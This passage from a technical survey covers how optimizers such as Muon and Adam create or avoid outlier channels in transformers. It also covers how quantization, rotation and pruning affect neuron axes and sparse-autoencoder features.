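If a rotation $R$ turns $B$ into $RB$, the decomposition becomes $(RU)\Sigma V^{\top}$, because the columns of $RU$ are still perpendicular unit vectors. Muon's update is then $RUV^{\top}$, which is the original update rotated by $R$. The same holds for rotating the input side. The approximation preserves this property exactly, apart from rounding, because $(RX)(RX)^{\top}(RX)=R\,XX^{\top}X$.

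Take the gradient matrix on the left below, and rotate it by the 53 degrees used in earlier sections:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1.8&-0.8\\2.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the first step, Muon and Adam both turn the original matrix into the identity (ignoring the step size and the minus sign). For the rotated matrix, Muon's update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

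which is the identity rotated by 53 degrees. Adam replaces every entry by its sign and gets

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adam's update, rotated back to the original axes, has diagonal entries of 1.4 and off-diagonal entries of 0.2 and −0.2, so it differs from the identity in both size and direction.

### A test for any optimizer

Singh gives a general criterion for which optimizers behave like Muon here. It applies to pairs of matrices that affect the model only through their product, such as an attention head's query and key matrices. Rotating the space between them by $Q$ leaves the loss unchanged and turns each gradient $G$ into $GQ$. An optimizer that preserves this symmetry must rotate its update in the same way.

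Singh proves that an update that uses only the current gradient does so exactly when it has the form

$$H(GG^{\top})\,G,$$

where $H$ is any rule that turns $GG^{\top}$ into a matrix. One direction of the proof is short. Rotating the gradient gives $GQQ^{\top}G^{\top}=GG^{\top}$, so $H$ doesn't change, and the remaining $G$ supplies the rotation. For SGD, $H$ is the identity. For Muon without momentum, $H$ is $(GG^{\top})^{-1/2}$, since $GG^{\top}=U\Sigma^2U^{\top}$ and therefore

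$$(GG^{\top})^{-1/2}G=U\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}U\Sigma V^{\top}=UV^{\top}.$$

Adam does not have this form. Singh also proves that any optimizer whose first step applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry must fail. The formula does not cover optimizers that use past gradients, so Singh checks them separately.

| Optimizer | Respects the rotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | Yes | Its update is a weighted sum of gradients |
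| Scalar-Adam | Yes | All weights share one average of the squared gradient |
| Muon | Yes | It changes only the singular values |
| Shampoo | Yes | It rescales along directions taken from the gradients |
| Adam, RMSProp | No | Each weight has its own average |
| SignSGD, Lion | No | They take the sign of each entry |
| Adafactor | No | It averages squared entries over rows and columns |

Singh's criterion covers rotations on only one side of a matrix. The residual stream is on the output side of matrices that write to it and the input side of those that read from it, so an optimizer has to handle rotations on both sides, as Muon and SGD do. An optimizer that multiplied every gradient from the left by a fixed matrix would meet the criterion but fail for rotations on the other side.

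To test the theory, Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had the queries and keys of each head rotated together. As a control for rounding error, Singh trained other pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about $10^{-7}$.

On the first step, Adam separated the rotated pair about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair. By the end of training, the product of the query and key matrices differed by 56% between the two models in the rotated pair. A rotation inside a head can't change that product, so Adam had made their attention weights differ by more than a rotation. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the perturbed ones. Muon's rotated pair drifted apart later in training, but its perturbed pair drifted by the same amount, which suggests that rounding error caused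 the drift.

This experiment shows that Adam's choice of solution depends on the axes, but that dependence may not explain everything distinctive about Adam. Singh also tested the optimizers on recovering a simple 40 × 40 matrix from limited measurements. Adam's error was 0.57 and scalar-Adam's was 0.20. A version of Adam that shared one average along each row, which restores the symmetry but keeps step sizes that differ between rows, had an error of 0.46. Breaking the symmetry therefore accounted for only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, and uneven step sizes accounted for the rest.

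### Earlier attempts to prevent outliers

He and colleagues (2024) studied both the architecture and the optimizer. With AdamW (Adam with weight decay), outlier channels appeared under every kind of normalization they tried, whether it came before or after each layer. A version with no learned gains had the highest kurtosis, so the gains couldn't be the only cause.

The Outlier Protected block is a transformer block without the usual normalization. It scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream, which keeps the stream from growing too fast, and normalizes the queries and keys, which stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens. The block matched the standard one in perplexity at 320 million and 1.2 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, it reached about the same loss and kept peak kurtosis below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard block.

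He and colleagues also tested two matrix optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP. Shampoo accumulates $L=\sum GG^{\top}$ and $R=\sum G^{\top}G$ over training and updates the weights with

$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}.$$

If Shampoo's sums contain only the current gradient, its update reduces to $UV^{\top}$, so Muon is close to a version of Shampoo that uses past gradients only through momentum. SOAP rotates each gradient into the eigenvectors of Shampoo's sums, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. It still adapts step sizes along particular axes, but those axes come from each matrix's own gradients, so the layers don't share them. OrthoAdam, described in an earlier section, also runs Adam in rotated axes, but its axes are random.

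The results below are for models with 125 million parameters. Kurtosis here is He and colleagues' per-channel version, whose minimum is 1.

| Transformer block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

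SOAP lowered both kurtosis and perplexity in every block, so avoiding outliers did not reduce accuracy here. The reduction was much smaller with gated attention, a design that lets heads switch themselves off, so the optimizer's effect depends on the architecture.

### The Outlier-Safe Pre-Training ablation

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test of Muon in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each and measured the excess kurtosis of the activations.

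Besides the optimizer, they varied two parts of the architecture. With "single gain", all channels share one normalization gain. "Embedding projection" adds a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. These matrices let the embeddings use different axes from the residual stream. They can be multiplied into the embeddings after training, so the finished model has the usual form.

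| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam on the embeddings | 1575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon on the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon, Adam on the embeddings, embedding projection | 703.23 | 12.3 |
| Muon, Adam on the embeddings, single gain | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon, Adam on the embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon in its usual form, with Adam on the embeddings, lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon for the embeddings as well lowered it by 80%, but made perplexity slightly worse and slowed training by another 6%. The single gain was the most effective change to the architecture, but only the full recipe brought excess kurtosis close to 0.

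The reason so much remained when Muon also trained the embeddings depends partly on how Park and colleagues trained the per-channel gains. They don't specify this, but they do state that they used Adam only for the embeddings. The Muon code in the accompanying repository, dmis-lab's *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), also accepts parameters that aren't matrices, so Muon probably trained the gains. A vector of gains is like a one-column matrix and has a single singular value, so Muon would give its update a fixed length and keep its direction, without rescaling each gain separately.

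If so, Adam trained none of that model's parameters, and its remaining outliers must have another cause. The gains are the obvious candidate, because they make the architecture treat channels differently. If two channels have equal values but gains of 3 and 1, the next layer receives the first at three times the strength of the second. Multiplying the gains into the next matrix removes this asymmetry from a finished model, but during training they are separate parameters, and the gradients depend on them. Even an optimizer with no preferred axes would follow those gradients. This would also explain the high kurtosis that Kaul and colleagues saw with OrthoAdam and per-channel gains.

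Removing the gains did nothing for He and colleagues, but for Park and colleagues it was the most effective single change. These results fit together if Adam and per-channel gains can each produce outliers without the other. He and colleagues removed the gains but kept AdamW for all the parameters. Park and colleagues had already replaced it for most of them, which left the gains as a major remaining cause. (Park and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence that normalization without gains prevents outliers, but under AdamW it found the opposite.)

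The table lacks a model trained with Muon on every parameter and with a single gain. Such a model would show whether the embedding projection is needed only because Adam trains the embeddings. Each row also reports only one model, so the difference between 1,819 and 1,575 could be partly due to chance. Park and colleagues did not report the first token separately, so massive activations there could account for some of the kurtosis.

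They later trained the full recipe and an Adam baseline on 1 trillion tokens. The full recipe kept kurtosis low throughout and trained about 2% slower than Adam. Before quantization, its average score over ten benchmarks was 44.4, against 45.9 for Adam. Preventing the outliers may therefore have reduced accuracy somewhat, even though perplexity had been slightly better in the shorter runs.

The model trained with the full recipe had no massive activations but still had attention sinks. The query and key vectors behind the sinks had very large values in a few channels in the Adam model, while in the full-recipe model the values were spread over many channels. This resembles the shared-rotation experiment by Elhage and colleagues, where a model did the same computation without concentrating it in particular channels.

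### Why did SGD do so much better?

Caples and Neuhaus found an excess kurtosis of about 0 with SGD, but with Muon it was still in the hundreds, even when Muon trained the embeddings. Both optimizers treat all axes alike, so Singh's criterion can't explain the difference.

Model size and training length might explain the difference between the SGD and Muon results. The SGD model was over 100 times smaller than the Muon models and trained only on simple children's stories, while the Muon models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, code and other material. Outliers may need more training than the SGD model received, or they may appear only when a model learns something that small models don't.

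Alternatively, the optimizers may interact differently with the gains. SGD's step shrinks when the gradient is small, so gains with weak gradients would stay near their starting value and the channels would remain almost equivalent. Muon's step has the same size even when the gradient is weak, so it could move the gains much further apart. This would fit the results, but nobody appears to have tested it. Kaul and colleagues' SGD models also had low kurtosis, but they used a single gain, so they don't help test this explanation.

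The SGD result is good evidence that outliers are avoidable, but not that every optimizer without preferred axes will avoid them. One could test this directly by training models of the same size with SGD and Muon, each with per-channel gains and with a single gain.

### Muon in current models

Developers of large open models are already moving away from Adam for reasons unrelated to interpretability. NVIDIA and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a blog post on a faster version of Muon, both list GLM-5 and models in the Kimi K2 family as trained with Muon. According to the post, Muon is attractive because it needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss, although each step takes more computation due to the extra matrix multiplications.

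They don't usually move away from it completely. According to Wang and colleagues, the original implementation of Muon keeps Adam for the token embeddings and the output layer. The version in PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks, accepts only two-dimensional parameters, and its documentation recommends AdamW for biases, embeddings and everything that isn't a matrix. That includes normalization gains. (The example code there selects parameters only by their number of dimensions. An embedding is also a matrix, so anyone who copies the code literally will train the embeddings with Muon.)

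The main parameters still trained with Adam all involve the residual stream's channels. The embedding writes to them, the output layer reads from them, and each gain multiplies one of them. Adam can therefore still favour particular channels. A large model trained this way with per-channel gains could well have outlier channels, so knowing that it was trained with a matrix optimizer isn't enough to rule them out.

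Wang and colleagues tested which matrices benefit most from Muon, using a model with 160 million parameters. Validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and MLP matrices. Using Muon on only the queries and keys gave 3.89, or 9% of the improvement, while using it on only the values, attention output and MLP gave 3.59, or 94%. A designer could therefore train the queries and keys with Adam with little increase in loss. But those matrices read directly from the residual stream, so this would give Adam another way to favour the stream's channels.

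### What Muon-trained models learn

Wang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model of memory. Suppose a weight matrix stores facts by mapping a "key" vector, such as one for "the United Nations headquarters is located in", to a "value" vector, such as one for "New York City". Each fact contributes its own direction to the gradient, and common facts contribute more. Muon takes equal steps in all these directions, so the matrix can learn rare facts at the same time as common ones.

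Adam can do this too, but only if the facts line up with its axes. Suppose a common fact contributes nine times as much to the gradient as a rare one. If each lies on its own axis, the gradient is the matrix on the left. If both lie at 45 degrees to the axes, it is the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first case, Adam's first step is the identity, which moves both facts equally. In the second, every entry of the gradient is positive, so Adam's first step is a matrix of ones, which moves only the common fact. Muon's step is the identity in both cases.

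This is a toy calculation, but it agrees with a proof by Wang and colleagues that, in a one-layer model, Muon learns common and rare facts at balanced rates, while Adam's balance depends on the embeddings. In their experiments, both optimizers learned the common facts well, and Muon did better on the rare ones. Muon's weight matrices also had more even singular values, so they relied less on a few dominant directions.

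Learning more directions doesn't always help. In Singh's matrix-recovery task, Muon beat gradient descent when the target had exactly three directions, but did worse than gradient descent once weaker directions made up more than about 4% of the target's squared size. *To Use or not to Use Muon*, which Singh cites, found that Muon can be more prone to fitting spurious features, depending on the data. But Ruan and colleagues found that features learned with Muon held up better on corrupted inputs, as the previous section described.

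Adam is closer to Muon than SGD is on this measure. Singh calculated the effective rank of what training added to each attention head, which is roughly the number of directions the change uses, and found 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. Adam already strengthens weak directions compared with SGD, as a side effect of giving relatively large steps to weights with small gradients.

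None of these findings shows whether features align with the axes. Rotating a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so a model could have very even singular values with or without outlier channels. Robustness and how well a model learns rare facts don't depend on the axes either. The optimizer could change what a model represents, where it represents it, or both. Studies of features have mostly measured what is represented, while studies of outliers have mostly measured where.

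### The neuron axes remain

Muon can remove the preference for particular axes only where the optimizer causes it. In an MLP, the elementwise nonlinearity distinguishes the neurons regardless of the optimizer.

Consider a layer with two ReLU neurons, one of which is off for the current batch. The gradient for that neuron's weights is exactly zero, so the gradient matrix, with one row per neuron, might be

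$$\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If there is no momentum from earlier steps, Muon turns this into

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inactive neuron's weights do not change. Muon's update rule does not depend on these axes, but the gradient it receives does, and Muon preserves that dependence. Singh's criterion concerns rotations that leave the loss unchanged, and rotating ReLU neurons changes the loss.

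The interference argument for giving features their own neurons therefore applies to Muon as much as to Adam. The closest experimental support is still *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, which trained tiny networks with gradient descent and momentum instead of Muon.

Park and colleagues' trillion-token models give a hint at a larger scale. They plotted activations in four layers of each model. In the full-recipe model, the inputs that these layers read from the residual stream had no outlier channels, but some neuron activations in layer 22 reached about 5,000, compared with a maximum of about 80 in the same layer of the Adam model. In the other three plotted layers, the full-recipe model's neuron activations peaked between about 12 and 40. In the 100-billion-token version, rotating the neuron activations lowered perplexity from 19.6 to 13.5 with 4-bit values throughout. This suggests that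 the large values were spread unevenly over the neurons, because rotation helps mainly by spreading them out.

The recipe that removed outlier channels from the residual stream still left large values concentrated on individual neurons, and in one layer these values were far larger than with Adam. These plots can't show whether the neurons became easier or harder to interpret.

Researchers could test this now, because dmis-lab has released all six models from the ablation. The models share an architecture, apart from the gains and the projection, and have similar perplexity. Researchers could train sparse autoencoders on each model's neurons and measure how concentrated the features are, as Nanda did, then repeat the measurement after a random rotation. If the argument above is right, the features should be more concentrated on the native neuron axes than on the rotated ones in all six models,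 including the one whose residual stream has an excess kurtosis of 0.04.

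## Quantization, rotation and compression

Developers often compress a language model before deploying it. Storing 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, and recent hardware also multiplies 4-bit numbers faster. Outlier channels can make low-bit storage less accurate, and a popular remedy is to rotate the trained model's residual stream. The rotation changes which axes the large values lie on, but it loses no information and leaves the MLP's neurons unchanged.

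### How one outlier ruins the rounding

A common 4-bit scheme stores only the whole numbers from −7 to 7. It divides each value in a vector by a scale and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Multiplying by the scale recovers an approximation of the vector. All the values share one scale, so it has to suit the largest of them. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) sets the scale to the largest absolute value divided by 7.

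For the vector (8, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), the scale is 8/7, or about 1.14. Dividing by the scale turns 8 into 7 and ±0.5 into about ±0.44, which rounds to 0. The recovered vector is (8, 0, 0, 0). Any value smaller in magnitude than a fourteenth of the largest is also rounded to 0.

Now multiply the vector by a normalized Hadamard matrix before rounding. All entries of this matrix have the same size, and its rows are perpendicular and have length 1:

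$$H=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is (4.25, 3.25, 4.25, 4.25), which has no outlier. The scale is now 0.61, the stored numbers are (7, 5, 7, 7), and the recovered vector is (4.25, 3.04, 4.25, 4.25). This matrix is its own inverse, so multiplying by it again rotates the recovered vector back to about (7.89, 0.61, −0.61, 0.61). The small values are no longer lost, and the length of the error vector falls from 0.87 to 0.21.

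A fixed matrix can also create outliers, as when it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0). Quantization methods therefore usually flip the signs of randomly chosen coordinates first. Flipping the last sign in this example gives (4, 4, 4, −4), which the matrix leaves unchanged.

### Folding the rotation into the weights

QuaRot applies the residual-stream rotation from the first section to a trained model, folding the rotation and the normalization gains into the weights. The model's outputs stay the same, and this rotation adds no computation at inference.

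Other parts of the model need rotations that run "online", as extra steps in the computation. Three operations get in the way of folding everything into the weights:

- **The MLP's nonlinearity** acts on each neuron separately, so the rotation has to come after it.
- **Attention patterns** differ between heads. One can fold a rotation within each head into the value and output matrices, but mixing values across heads has to wait until the heads have applied their patterns.
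- **Position encoding** changes the queries and keys after their weight matrices have produced them. QuaRot rotates both afterwards, and the two rotations cancel when the model multiplies queries by keys.

The MLP matters most here because it has neurons. The matrices that read from the stream undo its rotation, so before any rounding, the inputs to the nonlinearity are the same as in the original model. Rotating those inputs would change the function the MLP computes, as the SwiGLU example in an earlier section showed. QuaRot applies a Hadamard transform to the neurons only after the nonlinearity, and it folds the inverse into the next matrix.

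Suppose two neurons have activations (5, 0) and the next matrix weights them by (2, 1), so the output is 10. A two-dimensional Hadamard transform turns the activations into (3.54, 3.54) and the weights into (2.12, 0.71). The output is still 10, but anyone inspecting the transformed activations would think both neurons were active.

Before rotation methods, rounding a model's weights, activations and cached keys and values to 4 bits could severely degrade it. Ashkboos and colleagues compared QuaRot, which rotates channels, with SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales them. At 4 bits, SmoothQuant raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B from 5.47 to 83.12, while QuaRot raised it only to 6.10. For LLaMA-2 70B, QuaRot raised perplexity from 3.32 to 3.79 and lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 77.1% to 76.0%.

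### Some rotations work better than others

Without rounding, every rotation of the residual stream gives a model with the same outputs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *SpinQuant* that this is not true with rounding. They tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best gave an average benchmark accuracy 13 points higher than the worst. Random Hadamard matrices usually did better, but their accuracy still varied by up to 6 points.

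SpinQuant therefore learns its rotations, adjusting them to reduce the quantized model's loss while keeping the weights fixed. Learning the rotations took about half an hour or less for models with up to 8 billion parameters. With everything in 4 bits, LLaMA-2 7B averaged 64.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.9% at full precision. (QuaRot's averages cover a different set of benchmarks.) A version without the online rotations was enough when activations had 8 bits.

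*DFRot* (2024) traces the advantage of Hadamard matrices to the few tokens that have massive activations. At 8 bits, Hadamard and other random rotations both worked well. At 4 bits, Hadamard matrices were clearly better, but the gap disappeared when those tokens stayed in 16 bits. The gap may arise because a Hadamard matrix spreads a single huge value equally over all the coordinates, turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), for example. A random rotation spreads it unevenly, so in a stream with 4,096 channels the largest resulting value would typically be nearly four times the root mean square, which wastes much of the 4-bit range.

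Rounding is an elementwise nonlinearity, so it privileges whichever axes the numbers are stored in. A quantized model with a rotated stream has new special axes, chosen to make the rounding accurate. There is no reason for these axes to carry meaning, and after a Hadamard rotation each one is a mixture of all the original channels.

### A known rotation can be undone

Liu and colleagues measured the kurtosis of activations in layers of LLaMA-2 7B. It exceeded 200 in many layers and fell to about 3 after a random rotation. Multiplying the rotated activations by the inverse rotation restores the outlier channels and whatever meaning the native channels had, apart from rounding error. Someone who measured only the rotated model would miss this and conclude that its residual stream had no basis alignment.

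A researcher who has the original model can recover the rotation even if nobody saved it. The rotated embedding matrix is $E'=EQ$, where $E$ is the original, and one can solve for $Q$ because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has channels. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original stream also keeps working if one rotates its weights to match. To study the neurons, one only needs to record their activations after the nonlinearity and before the online transform.

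An inverse rotation can recover the outlier channels of a model that was rotated to remove them. A model trained without outliers, such as the full-recipe model from Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, has none to recover, although the two models may look equally free of outliers.

Preventing outliers also helped more than a partial rotation. When Park and colleagues rounded their models, trained on 100 billion tokens, to 4 bits throughout, the perplexity of the Adam baseline rose from 11.4 to about 80,000. An online Hadamard transform of its neurons reduced this only to about 30,000, since the outliers in the residual stream remained. The full-recipe model's perplexity stayed below 20 even without the transform. This comparison doesn't include a QuaRot-style rotation of the Adam model's residual stream, which would have been a stronger alternative.

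### Training in 4 bits

Newer number formats limit the damage from outliers without rotating the whole stream. NVFP4, a 4-bit format supported by NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, gives every block of 16 values its own scale, so an outlier can reduce precision only for the other 15 values in its block. Its levels are also closer together near zero: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. In the earlier example, the scale would be 8/6, and 0.5 would become 0.375, which rounds to 0.5. The recovered vector is (8, 0.67, −0.67, 0.67). Values round to zero only when their magnitude is below about 1/24 of the largest in the block.

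NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix multiplications in this format. The loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit baseline for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%.

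The recipe uses Hadamard transforms only when computing weight gradients. In smaller models, they brought no measurable benefit in the forward pass. A weight gradient is a sum over tokens, and the transform is applied along that dimension, so it mixes values of the same channel from 16 different tokens and keeps the channels separate. The matrix multiplication that computes the gradient also cancels the transform, apart from rounding error, so the gradient is in the usual axes. The nonlinearities, normalization layers and embeddings stay in higher precision.

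*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that NVIDIA still used this approach, and adopts the same restriction. It also describes a second recipe that transforms the gradients of the activations. This recipe mixes channels during the multiplication, but the result is again in the original axes. Neither recipe rotates the residual stream or its neurons, so training in 4 bits doesn't by itself remove either kind of basis alignment.

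Outlier channels appear during 4-bit training. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked activations throughout training and found that large values moved between channels early on, then settled in a small, fixed set of "hot channels". They estimate the rounding error in those channels and add a correction. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, their full recipe reduced the loss gap to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%. The correction makes the computation treat particular channels differently, which privileges the axes further.

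Dong and colleagues also identify SwiGLU as a source of outliers among the neurons. During training, each neuron's two sets of input weights increasingly point in the same direction. Both factors in SwiGLU's product then grow together, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. This might help explain the neuron values of about 5,000 in the Muon-trained model from the previous section.

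### Two alternatives to rotation

Rotation can't fix every case of a large value hiding small ones. Suppose every token's vector is (50, 50, 50, 50) plus small differences of size 1 that carry the useful information. No axis has much larger values than the others, but the scale is about 7, so rounding erases the differences. A Hadamard transform would only move the large common part onto one axis. Subtracting that common part before quantizing would work much better.

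Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that a few percent of the singular values dominate the weights, activations and gradients of large models, and that block-wise 4-bit rounding can turn nearly half of a matrix's values into zeros. Their method, *Metis*, similarly splits each matrix into its few dominant directions and a remainder, but does so during training, and rounds the two separately. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on 100 billion tokens had a training loss 0.4% above that of 16-bit training. Singular values don't depend on the axes, so the method handles strong directions whether or not they lie along channels.

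*Bit-by-Bit* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the axes and splits the worst channels in two. Both copies carry the same activation, and each gets about half the original weight. With a scale of 1, for example, a weight of 7 becomes 4 and 3. Splitting narrows the range the weights have to cover. Combined with training at gradually lower precision, it gave LLaMA-2 7B a perplexity of 7.72 with 2-bit weights and activations, compared with 5.47 at full precision. An interpretability researcher would find some duplicated channels but no mixing between channels.

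### What lossy compression does to neurons

Rotation is reversible, but most compression isn't. The table shows what one would expect from how each method works.

| Method | Neuron axes | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Kept | Same number of dimensions, but weak features blur |
| Unstructured pruning (zeroing single weights) | Kept | Same number of dimensions, but some features may disappear |
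| N:M pruning (keeping N of every M weights) | Kept, and the order of the coordinates starts to matter | As for unstructured pruning |
| Removing whole neurons | Kept for the neurons that remain | Rises if the model relearns the lost features |
| Low-rank factorization | Kept | Rises in the new, narrower layer |
| Distillation into a smaller model | The new model forms its own | Rises if the features shrink less than the model |

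None of these methods replaces the elementwise nonlinearity, so the reason for features to align with neurons remains. One has to measure whether the same neurons still represent the same features.

### Neurons and features after rounding

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) examined neurons just after the activation function in the first, middle and last layers of several models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They called a neuron dead if its activation stayed at or near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits, and the share changed just as little in the other models.

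The number of neurons that contributed strongly to the models' answers was less stable. From 16 to 4 bits, it rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. These counts don't show whether the same neurons stayed important, but they suggest that rounding doesn't drastically change how a model uses its neurons.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tracked individual features instead. Duan rounded the weights of two models, ran the same text through the original and rounded versions, and applied the same SAE to both residual streams. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

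| Weight precision | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in perplexity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 bits | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 bits | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 bits | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 bits | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were degraded but not lost, and in Gemma none had a correlation below 0.5. A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. This fits the rounding example, where the small values disappeared first.

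Duan emphasizes that perplexity can improve while features degrade, but the perplexity results are doubtful. Unmodified Gemma-2-2B scored 459 on WikiText-2, or 46 with more context, while Park and colleagues' smaller 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 11.4, so something in Duan's setup was probably wrong. Pythia-70M showed no such improvement in perplexity.

The 4-bit result is also weak evidence about carefully quantized models, because Duan gave each row of a weight matrix a single scale and rounded to the nearest level, which is cruder than QuaRot's default method or NVFP4's small blocks. A more useful test would be to apply the same SAE to a QuaRot model after undoing its rotation. One could also test whether steering or circuit analysis still works, since a correlation of 0.8 might be enough for some purposes.

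### Pruning

The simplest form of pruning zeroes the smallest weights. Wanda, a popular alternative, scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of the activations it receives, then removes the weights with the lowest scores, which protects the connections to outlier channels. Suppose one weight of 0.1 reads from an outlier channel with a norm of 20, and another weight of 1 reads from an ordinary channel with a norm of 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, but Wanda would remove the second, because its score is 1 and the first weight's score is 2.

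Pruning also makes the axes of the residual stream matter more. As with the weight-sparse transformers discussed earlier, rotating a pruned matrix makes most of its zeros nonzero, which loses the savings from pruning. But pruning doesn't necessarily align the model's features with those axes, especially without further training.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned versions of three small language models. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE were each other's nearest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they removed half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B with Wanda, 71% of features survived and perplexity rose from 17.7 to 53. With magnitude pruning, 51% survived and perplexity rose to 2,583.

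It is suspicious that half of the features survived in a model with a perplexity of 2,583. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure. The SAEs for the original and pruned models appear to have used the same seed, so some features may match because they started with the same weights and changed little during training.

This could also affect the study's most striking result, that rare features survive better than common ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. A rare feature receives fewer updates during SAE training, so it might stay closer to its starting point. But Duan used a single fixed SAE, which avoids this problem, and also found that frequently active features were more vulnerable, so the pattern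 is probably at least partly real.

Duan's comparison also suggests that rounding and pruning damage much the same features. When pruning was set to produce about the same perplexity as 6-bit rounding, the rank correlation between the damage from the two methods was 0.98 in both models. Borobia and colleagues found that the features that survived pruning best mattered no more to the model's output than those that survived worst.

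SAEs trained on a model seem to remain usable after the model is moderately pruned. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, then compared the original SAEs with ones retrained on the pruned models. The two did about equally well. On one measure of how well the reconstruction preserved Gemma's outputs, where 1 is perfect, the original SAE scored 0.85 and the retrained one 0.82.

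An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 1B after pruning half the model's weights with Wanda. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning, but the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to about 34,000.

These studies all used unstructured pruning. N:M pruning, which some hardware can run faster, might keep the two largest of every four neighbouring weights. If a row contains (5, 4, 3, 1) followed by (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1), it keeps 0.5 and 0.4 but drops 3. Reordering the coordinates could keep the 3, so swapping two neurons can change the result. This ties the computation more closely to the axes, but there is no obvious reason it would make features cleaner.

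Removing whole neurons has a more direct effect. If features A and B each have their own neuron, deleting B's neuron removes B. Further training could bring B back, but B would have to share a neuron with other features. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that sharing is worthwhile when features are rare, so a narrower model may have more polysemantic neurons. The remaining neurons would still form a privileged basis.

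Models can also be pruned after a rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues took QuaRot's symmetry from SliceGPT, an earlier method that rotates the weight matrices and then deletes some of their rows and columns. Reversing the rotation afterwards doesn't restore the original stream, because the deletion removes some directions.

### Low-rank factorization

Low-rank factorization replaces a large weight matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ of two thinner matrices. A matrix from 4,096 residual channels to 16,384 neurons has about 67 million weights, and factoring it through 1,024 intermediate dimensions reduces that to about 21 million. The nonlinearity still acts on the output of the product, so the neurons remain the same coordinates.

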